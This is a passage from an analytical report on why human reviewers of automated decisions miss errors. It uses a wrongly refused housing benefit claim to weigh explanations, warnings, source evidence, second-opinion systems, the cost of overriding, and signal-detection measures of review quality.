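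Romeo and Conti looked for studies of automation bias and over-reliance, so their collection may contain a larger share of failures than research on explanations as a whole. However, a separate meta-analysis of many experiments found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

A more recent experiment suggests that the form of the explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

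| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(For the list, GPT-4's accuracy and the share of radiologists who followed it refer to the first diagnosis. The ranges arise because the researchers separated cases with correct explanations from cases with incorrect ones.)

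Only the step-by-step reasoning made radiologists significantly more accurate than those working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped them recognise mistakes. Radiologists certainly recognised more mistakes with it than with the ranked list of five diagnoses, where they followed most of the AI's wrong answers. Such a list may seem complete and so discourage people from considering other diagnoses.

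Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the bare diagnosis. They also followed right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%), which would be surprising if they had relied on the reasoning to decide, though some may have noticed the fault and still agreed with the diagnosis. Part of the 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis probably came from better answers, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. But the advantage remained significant after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct.

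It disappeared in another analysis, limited to cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong. But accuracy with AI was between 90% and 96% in those cases, so GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them, and they provide little evidence about catching errors. Even the full set of 20 cases provides little, because the step-by-step answers were wrong in only four. An office could reasonably prefer step-by-step reasoning to a ranked list, but it shouldn't expect the steps to expose a wrong refusal unless the reviewer can check each step.

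### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score gives reviewers even less to check. A reviewer who sees "refuse, 94%" can't compare the 94% with anything in the file. Reviewers can use the score only to decide how closely to look, and it is a poor guide when the system is wrong with high confidence, as it is about the woman's income.

Reviewers may also rely on a single score instead of using it to decide what to check. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people chose job candidates using an AI dashboard. Some saw one overall matching score, while others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Those shown the single score checked less, although their decisions were no worse. In the benefits office, one score for the whole claim could hide that the system's confidence is high for the rent but low for the income.

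The office could instead show how often the system is wrong in general. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings on an invented medical task. People classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. In the first part, an AI suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures and was wrong on 10, all with the same mixture of cells. In the second part, people worked without the AI.

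In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy. On the pictures the AI got wrong, the "20% wrong" group made errors 13% of the time, the "80% correct" group 20%, and the uninformed group 29%. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group during the second half of the AI-assisted part. The two informed groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment only weakly supports stating the error rate instead of the accuracy.

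Knowing how often the AI erred was also not enough to make people override it. The uninformed students guessed an error rate of 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's guess, but they still followed more wrong suggestions than either of those groups. Students in Skitka's flight simulation also followed wrong instructions from an aid they knew could make mistakes.

The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Among the 198 people in the second, those who read the warning made errors on roughly 17% of the pictures the AI got wrong, compared with 30% for those who did not. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that never had AI help.

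| Group in the third experiment | Errors in the first part | Errors in the second part, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, without warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI in either part | 4% | 6% |

These figures cover only the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. People without AI rarely misclassified these pictures, so they were not difficult. With the AI present, the warning made almost no difference. After the AI was gone, warned people made fewer errors than unwarned people, but not significantly fewer. Vicente and Matute infer a benefit from an indirect comparison. The unwarned group still did significantly worse than people who had never had AI, while the warned group did not. This is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups would be, and it doesn't explain why the same warning had worked better in the second experiment.

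The errors that remained after the AI was gone matter for the benefits office too. Caseworkers who have spent months reading refusals that treat one good month as normal income may start to do the same when they decide claims alone. A sample of claims they decide without seeing the system's answer would then miss some of the system's errors. The office could ask people who don't normally work with the system to decide part of that sample.

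Warnings can also make people trust a system too little. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which people trusted a fair model less after reading that it might be biased. They recommend that warnings match the system's actual accuracy. For the woman's claim, an error rate for refusals involving irregular earnings would be more useful than one for all claims, if the office has audited enough of those refusals to know the rate.

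### Source evidence

Payslips let the reviewer check the system's answer against something the system did not write. They show what the woman earned each month, so the reviewer can work out whether the system's figure is typical. This should help most when checking is much quicker than deciding the claim from scratch, as Sánchez's proposal about hard-to-check recommendations implies. It also fits maze experiments, summarised by Romeo and Conti, in which explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. The researchers who ran them argue that people weigh effort against benefit, and find an easy explanation most worthwhile when the task is hard.

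Few studies have directly tested the effect of showing reviewers source evidence. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) gave one radiologist the reference passages an AI system had retrieved for a set of questions. The radiologist answered substantially more questions correctly with the passages than without them. On a second set of questions, from another institution, the improvement was not significant. One person's results are not enough to establish how reviewers in general would do, and the experiment did not test whether the passages helped someone reject a wrong answer.

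Showing reviewers the relevant rules can be as useful as showing them the documents. In an experiment on loan applications with 40 students, also covered in Romeo and Conti's review, participants who received relevant knowledge about lending along with the AI's prediction relied less on wrong predictions. A benefits reviewer who sees the rule on irregular income beside the earnings knows what to look for.

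Source evidence can mislead when the system chooses it. Suppose the screen links the figure of €1,640 to the payslip it came from. The reviewer opens the link, finds €1,640 on the payslip and approves the refusal. The figure is accurate, but the other five payslips would have shown that the month was exceptional. A reviewer can use such a link to catch an invented or misread figure, but not to find what the system left out. The same limit applies to a system that retrieves passages from a library. The radiology system searched only the website Radiopaedia, so it could not have shown the radiologist anything that was missing there.

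The office should therefore decide which documents appear for each type of claim, regardless of which ones the system used. It also has to keep them short enough to read. Romeo and Conti warn that more detail can overwhelm people when a task is already demanding. A reviewer with eight minutes won't have time to read forty scanned pages, but could compare six monthly totals, each linked to its payslip, in seconds.

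### A second opinion from another AI system

A second system can decide the same claim, and the reviewer can look into any disagreement. This helps only when the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 50 of the day's 1,000 claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only two or three claims. But if they share half of their mistakes, for example because both take the claimant's income from the same document-reading software, both will be wrong on 25.

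| | Unrelated mistakes | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the systems disagree | 95 | 50 |
| First system's errors among those claims | 47.5 | 25 |
| First system's errors among claims on which they agree | 2.5 | 25 |

A reviewer who read only the claims on which the two systems disagreed would see nearly all of the errors if the systems' mistakes were unrelated. If the systems shared mistakes, they would agree on half of the errors, and the reviewer would have more reason than before to approve those. The office could easily and wrongly take this for greater reliability, because systems that share mistakes disagree less often.

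*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports the most relevant trial. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. In an earlier trial by the same group, flawed advice lowered the scores of trained physicians, and this one tested a possible remedy.

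One group of physicians saw only the AI recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of three models' confidence. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

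The score covers all six cases, so it does not measure how often reviewers caught the flawed recommendations. If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points. The interval is also wide enough to include a benefit too small to matter.

The trial also cannot show whether the benefit came from the accuracy figure, the rating or the combination, because every physician in the second group saw both. Separating them would take two more groups, one with only the accuracy figure and one with only the rating. The cues were also linked by design. Under the trial's registered rules, the light was red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

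Averaging the models' confidence ratings can hide a useful disagreement. Suppose that ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, and two models are 100% confident in a recommendation while the third is only 60% confident. The average is 87%, so the light is orange, as it would be if all three ratings were 87%. A physician who saw the separate ratings could ask why the third was lower.

The three raters were also less independent than they may appear. The registration lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, so one rater was apparently the model that had produced the recommendations. All three rated the answer they were shown without first diagnosing the patient themselves. Seeing an answer may anchor a model's rating, as physicians' diagnoses apparently anchored the model in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

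This matters more outside the trial, because the researchers inserted the trial's errors themselves. GPT-5.1 may well detect a mistake that someone else added to its answer, but it is less likely to detect its own, because whatever caused the mistake also makes it harder to detect. Models from other companies may share the mistake if they were trained on similar texts or received the same incomplete file. They would then be confident in the wrong answer, and the light would turn orange or even green when the physician most needed it to be red.

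### A screen for the housing claim

In the woman's case, suppose that the rules average irregular earnings over six months and refuse support above €900 a month. She earned €480, €0, €1,640, €390, €610 and €480, an average of €600, so she qualifies. The system took €1,640 as her normal income and proposed a refusal. A screen that follows the evidence could contain these elements:

| Element | What appears for this claim | Reason |
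|---|---|---|
| All the relevant earnings | Six monthly totals, each linked to its payslip, with the one the system used marked | The reviewer can check the figure in seconds, and the system can't leave out the other five months |
| The rule | "Average irregular earnings over six months" | Knowledge of lending helped students resist wrong predictions, according to Romeo and Conti |
| The system's reasoning, in steps | "Normal monthly income €1,640. Limit €900. Refuse." | Radiologists did better with steps than with a ranked list in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues |
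| An error rate for this type of claim | The share of such refusals that audits found to be wrong | Students told about errors followed fewer wrong suggestions in the first experiment by Vicente and Matute |
| A second system's income figure, if it differs | "€600, from all six payslips" | The reviewer can check a different figure against the payslips, which an average rating doesn't allow |

The earnings and the rule matter most, because reviewers can use them to work out the right answer even if everything else they are shown is wrong. If the office wants reviewers to judge first, it can show them only the earnings and the rule until they record a decision.

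The second system should read the payslips with different software and decide the claim without access to the first system's answer. Reviewers will soon learn that a missing second figure means the systems agree, and some will treat that as approval. The six monthly totals should therefore appear on every claim, even when the systems agree.

The screen leaves out an overall confidence score, a green light and a paragraph of fluent justification. The score and the light would give the reviewer nothing to check, and both could appear beside this refusal. A reviewer can easily doubt the line "Normal monthly income €1,640" when the next thing on the screen is a month with no earnings.

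## What it costs a reviewer to disagree

A reviewer who sees a month with no earnings beside the line "Normal monthly income €1,640" may realise at once that the refusal of the housing claim is wrong, but they still have to act on it. Suppose reviewers in the benefits office can accept a refusal with one click but have to follow a short procedure to override it, and each has a target of 45 files a day.

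| | Accepting the refusal | Overriding it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | One | Several, and the reviewer has to enter the correct income |
| Written reason | None | A paragraph for the file |
| Sign-off | None | A supervisor has to approve the change |
| Daily target | The reviewer moves on to the next file | The reviewer falls behind by a file or more |
| Blame for a mistake | The reviewer did what the system proposed | The reviewer alone chose to depart from the system |

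Reviewers have to take these steps only when they disagree, so every step favours acceptance. The office may still have a good reason for each one. It needs the correct income to pay the claim, developers can use the written reason to find the fault, and a supervisor may stop a careless or corrupt change.

Even the difference in clicks between agreeing and disagreeing may matter. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, found that participants readily kept suggestions they only loosely agreed with. It attributes this partly to the interface, which put the suggestions straight into the text, so that some participants saw them as the default rather than as something to accept or reject. Reviewers may see a proposed refusal that is already on the screen in the same way, although reviewing a claim is a different task from writing an essay.

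### When a reviewer lets a known error pass

Suppose that overriding takes ten minutes. If the reviewer accepts the wrong refusal and the woman appeals, the reviewer will spend an hour answering questions. But only 5% of claimants appeal, the share that Cigna expected for its rejections, so accepting takes three minutes of the reviewer's time on average. Overriding therefore takes seven minutes more, even if the reviewer is certain that the refusal is wrong.

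Most caseworkers would probably spend seven minutes to keep someone housed. The costs have more influence when the reviewer has doubts. Suppose that letting a wrong refusal stand would bother the reviewer as much as 20 minutes of extra work, which brings the cost of a wrong acceptance to 23 minutes. If they override a refusal that was right, they will spend 30 minutes explaining themselves to the supervisor, on top of the ten-minute procedure. Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's mind, that the refusal is wrong. Overriding is then the cheaper choice only if

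23*p* > 10 + 30(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be above about 75%. If both choices took the same effort and both kinds of mistake cost 23 minutes, the threshold would be 50%. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the refusal is wrong would override it under the second arrangement and accept it under the first.

Reviewers don't make such calculations, and the numbers are invented, but any burden reviewers face only when they override raises their threshold for overriding. They will then catch fewer errors but also override fewer correct decisions, so final outcomes could get better or worse.

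### Who gets the blame

The EDPS observes that reviewers may hesitate to override the system because they fear the consequences, particularly if it later turns out to have been right. An override is also easier to notice than a wrong acceptance, because it leaves a record and may go to a supervisor the same day. If a reviewer wrongly accepts the system's refusal of a claim, the case looks like any other refusal unless the claimant appeals.

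Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone seems to imply that accepting a system's output is also risky for reviewers, if organisations blame them for failing to stop it. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in an automated system the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The EDPS gives the example of "pilot error", a label that can hide poor training, flawed procedures or a badly designed cockpit.

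Reviewers in the same office can face both kinds of blame because blame for accepting an error comes rarely, perhaps after a scandal, while overriding brings trouble every time. Harsher punishment for accepting errors would therefore be a clumsy way to balance the two. If 5% of claimants appeal, each appeal would have to take 200 minutes of the reviewer's time before accepting a wrong refusal took as long, on average, as the ten-minute override procedure. Reviewers who feared such a penalty might also override correct refusals to be safe.

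The EDPS recommends that when a reviewer misses an error, organisations examine the whole arrangement, including the reviewer's tools, the number of alerts and the procedures. For the housing claim, investigators would ask why the reviewer clicked "accept", why the system used one month's earnings and why the reviewer had so little time.

### An experiment on having to supply the correction

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested one of the burdens in the table, having to enter the right answer. They paid 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each of ten screens showed a table from a company report and a figure that was presented as the AI's but chosen by the researchers. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and a randomly selected half also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

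The researchers expected the extra work to discourage corrections, since earlier survey research had found that people tend to avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions. The results covered the last seven screens, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one. As expected, people who had to enter a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect and let more wrong ones through, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Those who had to enter corrections judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task.

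The abstract emphasises the missed errors, although the paper also describes the underreporting as a "weak tendency". With four wrong figures for every three right ones, accuracy stays level only if the false override rate falls by 4 percentage points for every 3 points the catch rate falls, so the false override rate must have fallen more. In the benefits office, where 950 of 1,000 decisions are right, changes of that size would mean that reviewers miss one or two more errors a day but override 38 fewer correct decisions.

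One possible explanation is that people who have to enter the correct value must look for it, and sometimes find that the AI's figure was right. Beck and colleagues did not test this. If it is true, an office should distinguish between effort that sends the reviewer back to the evidence and effort that doesn't. Entering the woman's average income requires looking at the payslips, but waiting for a supervisor's signature does not.

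Heavier burdens would probably have a larger effect than the experiment measured. Typing a number is a mild burden, and the researchers note that it might discourage people more in a task longer than ten screens. Participants also didn't risk annoying a supervisor or losing a job.

The kind of error mattered far more than the correction requirement. Participants caught 82% of wrong figures that contained a simple slip, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Among the participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no clear difference, perhaps because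 it was small or because people were already doing their best.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether an output is wrong and another correct it. In the benefits office, a reviewer could mark the refusal as wrong with one click and leave the new calculation to a colleague. This would remove the burden but might bring back some of the false overrides.

### Spanish police and the risk of further violence

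Spain introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, describes the procedure in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). An officer marked 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the software added up their weights to assign one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determined what protection the woman received. Officers could raise the level if they thought it too low, but they could not lower it. This version of VioGén used classical statistics instead of AI, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues point out in a research poster, but the officer was in much the same position as someone reviewing an AI output.

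According to Eticas, officers in 95% of cases kept the level that the VioGén algorithm assigned. The figure has become the standard example of people deferring to an algorithm, but Eticas took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a 2014 study, and the EDPS cites it as a finding of the Eticas audit. The New York Times, in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), gives about 95% as its own finding but does not explain how it got the number. These reports may therefore all rest on one measurement, made before the police adopted the 2019 version of the questionnaire.

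The 95% also doesn't show how many errors officers missed. If they raised 5% of the levels, they caught at most half of the errors if 10% of the levels were too low, but could have caught them all if only 2% were. The New York Times found that dozens of women whom the software had placed at no risk or low risk were later murdered. Those cases show that officers missed some grave errors, but not what share they caught. Outsiders could not easily work out that share, because the government had not published comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to open the algorithm to outside audit, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), an earlier article in the same newspaper.

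The interior ministry dismissed the Eticas audit, telling elDiario.es that it lacked academic rigour because it relied on 31 interviews when police had made more than five million assessments. That criticism applies to what Eticas concluded from its interviews, but not to the 95% figure, which came from elsewhere.

Raising a woman's risk level gave the police more work. They had to reassess a low-risk case within 60 days, a medium-risk case within 30, a high-risk case within 7 and an extreme-risk case within 72 hours. Moving a woman from low to high therefore meant at least eight reassessments in two months instead of one, in addition to the work of protecting her. None of these sources shows that the extra work discouraged officers from raising levels, but Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the software when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload.

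The ban on lowering a level is also an asymmetry, but a deliberate one. It protects a woman when an officer would rate her danger below the software's level. However, it also stops officers from correcting a level that is too high, so some patrols may go to women who need them less.

A court case shows why Spain might want such a rule. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband and asked the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and the officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level, without making further enquiries. In September 2020, the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, ruled against the interior ministry because the Guardia Civil had not protected her adequately. This account conflicts with the statement that officers could not lower a level, and the sources do not explain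 the difference. If the account is accurate, the officers overrode the algorithm and made the assessment worse.

Spain has since replaced the system with VioGén-2. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an interior ministry order, set its start date as 30 June 2025. According to The New York Times, the new software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and officers have to enter more information about her. Removing the no-risk label prevents the most dangerous wrong answer in every case, including those where an officer would not have overridden it.

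### Managers who discourage overrides

In the Polish employment offices that sorted job seekers into categories, some managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, according to the EDPS. An adviser who changed a category therefore caused a problem for the manager as well, whereas accepting a wrong category affected only the job seeker. The advisers also lacked clear guidelines on when and how to override, so they would have found it hard to defend a change their manager disliked.

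The EDPS gives no figure for how often advisers changed a category. Even a very low figure would have several possible explanations, since the managers' attitude was only one of the obstacles the advisers faced. Removing the managers' ban would have helped only advisers who had recognised a mistake.

Organisations can discourage overrides without forbidding them. The EDPS describes research by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests openly. Reviewers with full authority to override may still do so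 mainly when an error hurts their employer. In the benefits office, they might look harder for wrongly granted claims than for wrongly refused ones.

### When disagreeing is the easy choice

Hospital prescribing software creates the opposite problem. It interrupts clinicians with warnings about allergies, doses and possible drug interactions, and they dismiss most of them. Dismissing a warning usually takes a click or two, while heeding it can mean choosing another drug, ordering a test or calling a colleague. Like the reviewers in the benefits office, the clinicians take the easier option, but here that means disagreeing with the software.

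Effort is only part of the explanation, since many warnings are of little use. The clinician may already know about the interaction, or it may not matter for this patient. Suppose that 5 warnings in 100 matter. A clinician who dismisses all 100 without reading them has an override rate of 100% and is right 95 times, but exercises no judgement. In the terms used for the benefits office, this clinician has a catch rate of 100%, because they reject every useless warning, and a false override rate of 100%, because they also reject every useful one.

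Frequent overriding can therefore mean that the system produces too many poor outputs, that people have stopped reading them, or both. Each makes the other worse, because a clinician who has dismissed twenty useless warnings has little reason to read the next one. Requiring a written reason for every dismissal would be a poor solution. If each reason took 30 seconds, clinicians would spend more than 47 minutes justifying 95 sensible dismissals to make them think about 5 bad ones. The hospital would do better to switch off the warnings that almost never matter and make only the warnings about the most serious dangers hard to dismiss.

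### Twelve mistaken assumptions

One reason review fails is that disagreeing burdens the reviewer. The EDPS covers this problem in a list of twelve assumptions that organisations make about human oversight, and describes how each can be wrong.

| Assumption | What can happen instead |
|---|---|
| The system will work only in the conditions it was designed for | It meets conditions its designers did not foresee |
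| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It fails to recognise them, or has no means of handing them over |
| The system does not influence human judgement | Its output shapes which options the person considers |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person adopts the output because the system produced it |
| The reviewer has the authority to decide | The reviewer fears the consequences or feels unqualified |
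| People and machines work better together | The combination has the weaknesses of both |
| The reviewer has suitable means to override | The controls are slow or unclear, or the information comes too late |
| Explanations improve oversight | They make a flawed system look sound |
| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | The faults are too subtle to notice, and the organisation puts off repairs |
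| Reviewers know what to do | Nobody has told them when to intervene |
| Reviewers are able to do it | They are distracted, or can't take over quickly enough |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Targets and company goals pull them in another direction |

The EDPS supports the list of assumptions with individual cases and studies, which show that each assumption can fail but not how often. An office can still use the list to find out what is wrong before choosing a remedy. Making it easier to disagree would help a reviewer who fears the consequences of overriding or has to meet a target, but not one who never noticed the error.

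### Making it easier to disagree

The evidence for most remedies is indirect. It comes from EDPS recommendations and from cases in which the burden of disagreeing seems to have discouraged reviewers from overriding the AI, not from trials in which an office removed that burden and counted the errors reviewers caught.

One remedy is to make accepting and overriding take the same effort. The office could ask reviewers to enter the woman's normal monthly income from the payslips before they accept or override the refusal. At 30 seconds a file, this would take about 67 of the three reviewers' 1,080 minutes a day. The screen should hide the system's own figure until the reviewer has entered one, so that they can't copy it. Beck and colleagues required the correct value only from people who rejected a figure, so their experiment doesn't show how well this would work.

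Written reasons are harder to equalise, because requiring one for every acceptance would take too long and reviewers would soon resort to stock phrases. The office could instead require reasons for a random sample of all decisions, and tell reviewers which files are in the sample only after they have decided. Suppose reviewers override 30 of the day's 135 files and each reason takes three minutes to write. Requiring a reason for every override takes 90 minutes. Requiring one for a fifth of all decisions takes 81 minutes and favours neither choice. If the office sampled only acceptances and still required a reason for every override, overriding would remain more work than accepting. The drawback of sampling overrides too is that developers would receive fewer explanations of what the system got wrong.

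An office that wants one choice to be harder than the other can attach the extra effort to the more harmful outcome instead of to disagreement with the system. VioGén's ban on lowering a risk level did this, as does the child welfare hotline's rule on dismissing high-risk calls. The benefits office could require a reason for every refusal, including one the system proposed. The reviewer of the housing claim would have to give a reason for refusing the woman's claim but not for paying it. Some reviewers would probably grant doubtful claims to avoid writing a reason, so the office would have to decide how many wrong payments it would accept to prevent wrong refusals.

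If disagreements with the system go automatically to a second reviewer, the first doesn't have to persuade anyone or wait for a supervisor's approval. This works best when reviewers judge each case before seeing the system's proposal, because they then can't agree with it just to avoid a second review.

Reviewers also need protection when an override turns out to be wrong. The EDPS says they can act freely only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences from their employer. The Polish case suggests that a formal power to override is not enough. The office would therefore have to forbid managers from blocking overrides and judge reviewers by whether they examined the evidence. Mosier and colleagues found a link between accountability and double-checking, which gives this weak support.

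Cases such as Robodebt, where staff had to meet targets for the number of debt notices, support removing speed targets. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time for the kind of decision they make. A benefits office can drop the target of 45 files and still control its queue, because it decides how many files to send to reviewers. If reviewers need more than eight minutes a file, the office can send them fewer, first leaving out the files least likely to cause harm. With a fixed target, reviewers would have to read less of each file.

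Feedback on outcomes could correct reviewers' sense of which choice is risky. Without it, they hear about overrides that a supervisor disputes but seldom about errors they accepted. The EDPS cites research in which showing people a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, practice that included feedback helped students find rare letters. Results from a random audit would cover both wrong refusals and wrong payments, whereas appeals alone would give reviewers a distorted picture because people hardly ever appeal against wrong payments.

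### A job that people can keep doing

Even with these changes, reviewing can be an unpleasant job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of experts in computer science and psychology to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the AI's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The groups then discussed what they had done and designed a better interface on paper.

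Many participants tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or making sure that borderline students received a fair grade. They wanted to know their responsibilities, understand the AI's abilities and how it reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with other reviewers and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with an existing theory of work design to derive twelve considerations for designing oversight interfaces. The theory holds that good work is stimulating, lets people develop mastery, gives them autonomy and contact with others, and makes tolerable demands.

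The workshops recorded what reviewers want, but did not test whether reviewers catch more errors when their job is more satisfying. There is some reason to expect they would, since a bored or resentful reviewer is less likely to spend ten minutes on an override. The EDPS similarly treats stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours as conditions for effective oversight. Its example is content moderators, who have seconds to judge violent or abusive material, often without psychological support.

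But reviewers may not enjoy the work that catches errors. Some workshop participants liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and pleasant to grade, where the AI probably doesn't make its worst mistakes. People in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues also tended to dislike the designs they caught the most errors with. The benefits office could therefore let reviewers choose the order in which they read their files, discuss difficult claims after recording a decision, and spend part of the week tracing the causes of repeated errors. It should not let them choose which files to read, because the files with irregular earnings would go to whoever had the least say.

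## Measuring whether review catches errors

Suppose the benefits office drops its target of 45 files a day and lets reviewers override a refusal with one click. Over the next month, they override twice as many decisions. They may be catching errors they used to let through, or they may be overturning correct decisions because it has become easy. Most offices can find their override rate because the software records every click, but they can't tell from that rate alone which of these has happened.

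### What the override rate implies

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Reviewers override a share *c* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the correct ones, so

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The office can read the override rate from its logs and estimate *e* by auditing a random sample, but many combinations of *c* and *f* would produce the same override rate. The formula does limit the catch rate, which can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 1%. In 1,000 decisions there are 50 errors and 10 overrides, so even if every override is justified, reviewers catch only 10 of the 50 errors, or 20%.

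If the office knows how often the system is wrong, it can therefore use a very low override rate to prove that reviewers miss most errors. It can't conclude much from a higher rate, because Team A and Team B had the same override rate but very different catch rates.

For claimants, the important figure is the share of final decisions that are wrong. It includes the errors that reviewers miss and the ones they create:

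final error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If 5% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of those but also override 1% of the correct ones, the final error rate is 2% + 0.95% = 2.95%. Review has cut the error rate by about two-fifths, and reviewers introduced nearly a third of the remaining errors. This calculation assumes that every justified override produces the right answer, which is true when the only choice is to grant or refuse. A reviewer who has to enter an amount could replace one wrong figure with another.

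### Ability and readiness to override

Signal detection theory separately measures how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much evidence they want before they override. A simple model assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, on a single scale. These impressions follow a bell curve for correct outputs and another with the same spread but a higher average for wrong ones. The reviewer overrides whenever the impression passes a threshold. Ability is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, called *d′* ("d prime"). The lower the threshold, the more readily the reviewer overrides.

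Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply the theory to people who check automated work. They use the standard formula

*d′* = z(*c*) − z(*f*),

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A team that overrides 1% of correct decisions has its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average correct decision, because 1% of the curve lies beyond that point. If it catches 60% of wrong decisions, the threshold is also 0.25 standard deviations below the average wrong decision. The two averages are therefore 2.58 apart. By the same calculation, *d′* is about 3.1 for Team A and 0.4 for Team B.

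Suppose the team with a *d′* of 2.58 becomes more willing to override but no better at judging files, and lowers its threshold until it overrides 10% of correct decisions. The threshold is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average correct decision and 1.30 below the average wrong one, so the team catches about 90% of errors. The table shows the effect on 1,000 decisions.

| | Overrides sparingly | Overrides readily |
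|---|---|---|
| False override rate | 1% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 90% |
| Errors missed | 20 | 4.9 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 9.5 | 95 |
| Wrong final decisions | 29.5 | about 100 |
| Harm, if a missed error counts 20 and a false override counts 1 | about 410 | about 190 |

With the lower threshold, about 10% of final decisions are wrong, twice as many as if nobody had reviewed them. But suppose that all 1,000 decisions are proposed refusals. A missed error then leaves someone without housing support, while a false override pays someone who isn't entitled to it. If the office considers a missed error 20 times as harmful as a false override, the lower threshold causes less than half as much harm as the higher one. The lower threshold is the better policy whenever a missed error is more than about 5.6 times as harmful.

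The best threshold depends on how common errors are, how good the reviewer is at spotting them, and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives formulas for it. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as overriding a correct decision, this team should override just over 10% of correct decisions. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should override just under 1%. Each column in the table is therefore close to the best the team can do under one of these weightings. For proposed grants, the office may consider overriding a correct decision worse than missing an error, so the same reviewer could be right to override refusals readily and grants sparingly.

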